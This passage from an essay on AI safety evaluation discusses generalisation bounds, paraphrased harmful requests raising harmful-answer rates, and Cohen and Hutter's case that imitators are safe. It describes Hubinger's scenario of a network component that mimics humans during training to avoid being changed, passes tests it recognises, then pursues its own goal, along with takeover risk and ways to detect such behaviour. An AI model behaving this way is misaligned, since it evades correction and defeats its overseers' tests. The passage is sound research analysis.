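Angell and colleagues recently found a similar problem in language models. They had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safety training, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording to 0.28 with the worst of 25 paraphrases. The first probability is too small to check by ordinary sampling, but the second means about one harmful answer in every four attempts. A test with fixed wording could therefore badly underestimate the risk from users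 who ask for the same thing in their own words.

### Guarantees for new environments

Some PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a policy's cost in "new environments", though this does not necessarily mean that they protect against changed conditions. Roboticists have computed such bounds for robots that grasp mugs, push objects and navigate indoors. They use imitation to build a prior P over policies, then adjust the distribution Q on a further set of training environments to make the bound small.

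Each environment counts as one example in the PAC-Bayes theorem, and a cost between 0 and 1 replaces the error. With 1,000 training environments and a divergence of 10 nats, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.09 above the average training cost. A new environment here means another draw from the same distribution, such as a mug that the robot has never seen but that comes from the range of mugs the designers sampled. The theorem gives no guarantee for objects outside that range, such as a teapot.

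Like the bound for answers that a program can check, this bound includes the effects of the policy's own mistakes, but repeated runs in one environment do not add independent examples. If the engineers test a finished learner in 20 buildings that it did not train in, and it works in all of them, then at 95% confidence it could still fail in up to 14% of buildings from the same distribution, however many episodes they run in each.

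### Whether good imitation is enough for safety

Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators are safe on the grounds that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one. Since training aims to make imitators hard to tell from humans, they think anyone who predicts catastrophe must carefully justify each step of the story.

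Low average error can hide a rare but serious fault. The learner with the warning light acts badly whenever the light comes on, yet passes 97% of tests. A catastrophic imitator might be hard to distinguish from a human until the catastrophe happens. Training would also only weakly penalise such a fault. If the learner gives the expert's action a probability of 0.001 whenever the light is on, its average log loss rises by only about 0.000007 nats per step.

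For whole episodes, the argument becomes an inequality. If the expert and the learner are deterministic and face the same conditions, then for any event E,

Pr[E with the learner in charge] ≤ Pr[E with the expert in charge] + ρ.

If the expert never causes a catastrophe, the learner therefore causes one with probability at most ρ in any episode. But 300 error-free episodes only show that ρ is at most 0.01. Keeping the total risk below 1% over a million episodes requires a ρ of about 10⁻⁸, which would take 300 million error-free episodes to certify. If the expert randomises, the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of episodes replaces ρ.

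Cohen and Hutter reply that even if such a policy is possible, someone still has to explain why training would produce it. Most of their essay examines six proposed explanations. One, which they attribute to David Krueger, is that pursuing a goal optimally may be simpler to describe than pursuing it as a human would, so an imitator might learn to do that instead. For most goals, the optimal approach involves taking control. They answer that a model has to fit all the data, and that one that matched humans in most contexts and an optimal planner in a few would be "curiously cumbersome".

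That reply is stronger against elaborate exceptions than against simple mistakes. A learner that ignores the warning light is simpler than one that responds to it correctly, so a preference for simplicity makes that error more likely. However, taking control of humanity would require a long series of competent actions. If harmful errors were independent and occurred once in a million steps, ten in a row would have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. The danger comes from linked errors, where one rare trigger changes everything the system does afterwards. A low average error doesn't rule out such a trigger, but ordinary rare mistakes are only weak evidence for one.

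The explanation that matters most for testing comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitation. Part of a network might have its own goal, imitate humans during training to avoid being changed, and pursue that goal once the system is in use. Such a network could pass every test that it recognised as a test. Cohen and Hutter make two objections. First, the goal-directed part affects only a computation that soon ends during training, so it has little reason to form beliefs about a world that continues afterwards. Second, its only role in training is to approve the output of the part that imitates humans. A constant "yes" would do this equally well, so further training should replace the goal-directed part. They say the second objection is "not a knockdown argument" because it depends on the network's architecture.

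To look for such a network, Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from a distribution wide enough to give every situation that arises in use at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the network would do something catastrophic. This turns a change of conditions into a rare event under fixed conditions. The method would require estimating far smaller probabilities, for far more complex behaviour, than anyone has estimated in the experiments on small transformers.

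Generalisation bounds are relevant to Cohen and Hutter's premise that the imitator will imitate humans well, but only in situations like the recorded ones, and the number of examples limits their precision. They don't show whether training favours policies with rare harmful exceptions, because a policy can have the same training error and nearly the same complexity with or without such an exception. They also assume that the conditions in use will match those in the recordings.

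Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a limit on the probability of harm in each situation instead of on average. Their proposed system weights each theory of the world using a prior and the data. Before an action, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the harm probability from the theory with the largest product. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.001, and another has 0.1 and 0.5. The products are 0.0009 and 0.05, so the system uses 0.5 and blocks the action. If more data cuts the second theory's weight to 0.001, its product falls to 0.0005, and the system uses the first theory's harm probability of 0.001 instead.

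Bengio and colleagues prove that, with independent data, this figure is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof does not give the number of observations needed. It also requires the truth to have a prior weight above zero, as do the theorems for the imitator that asks for help.
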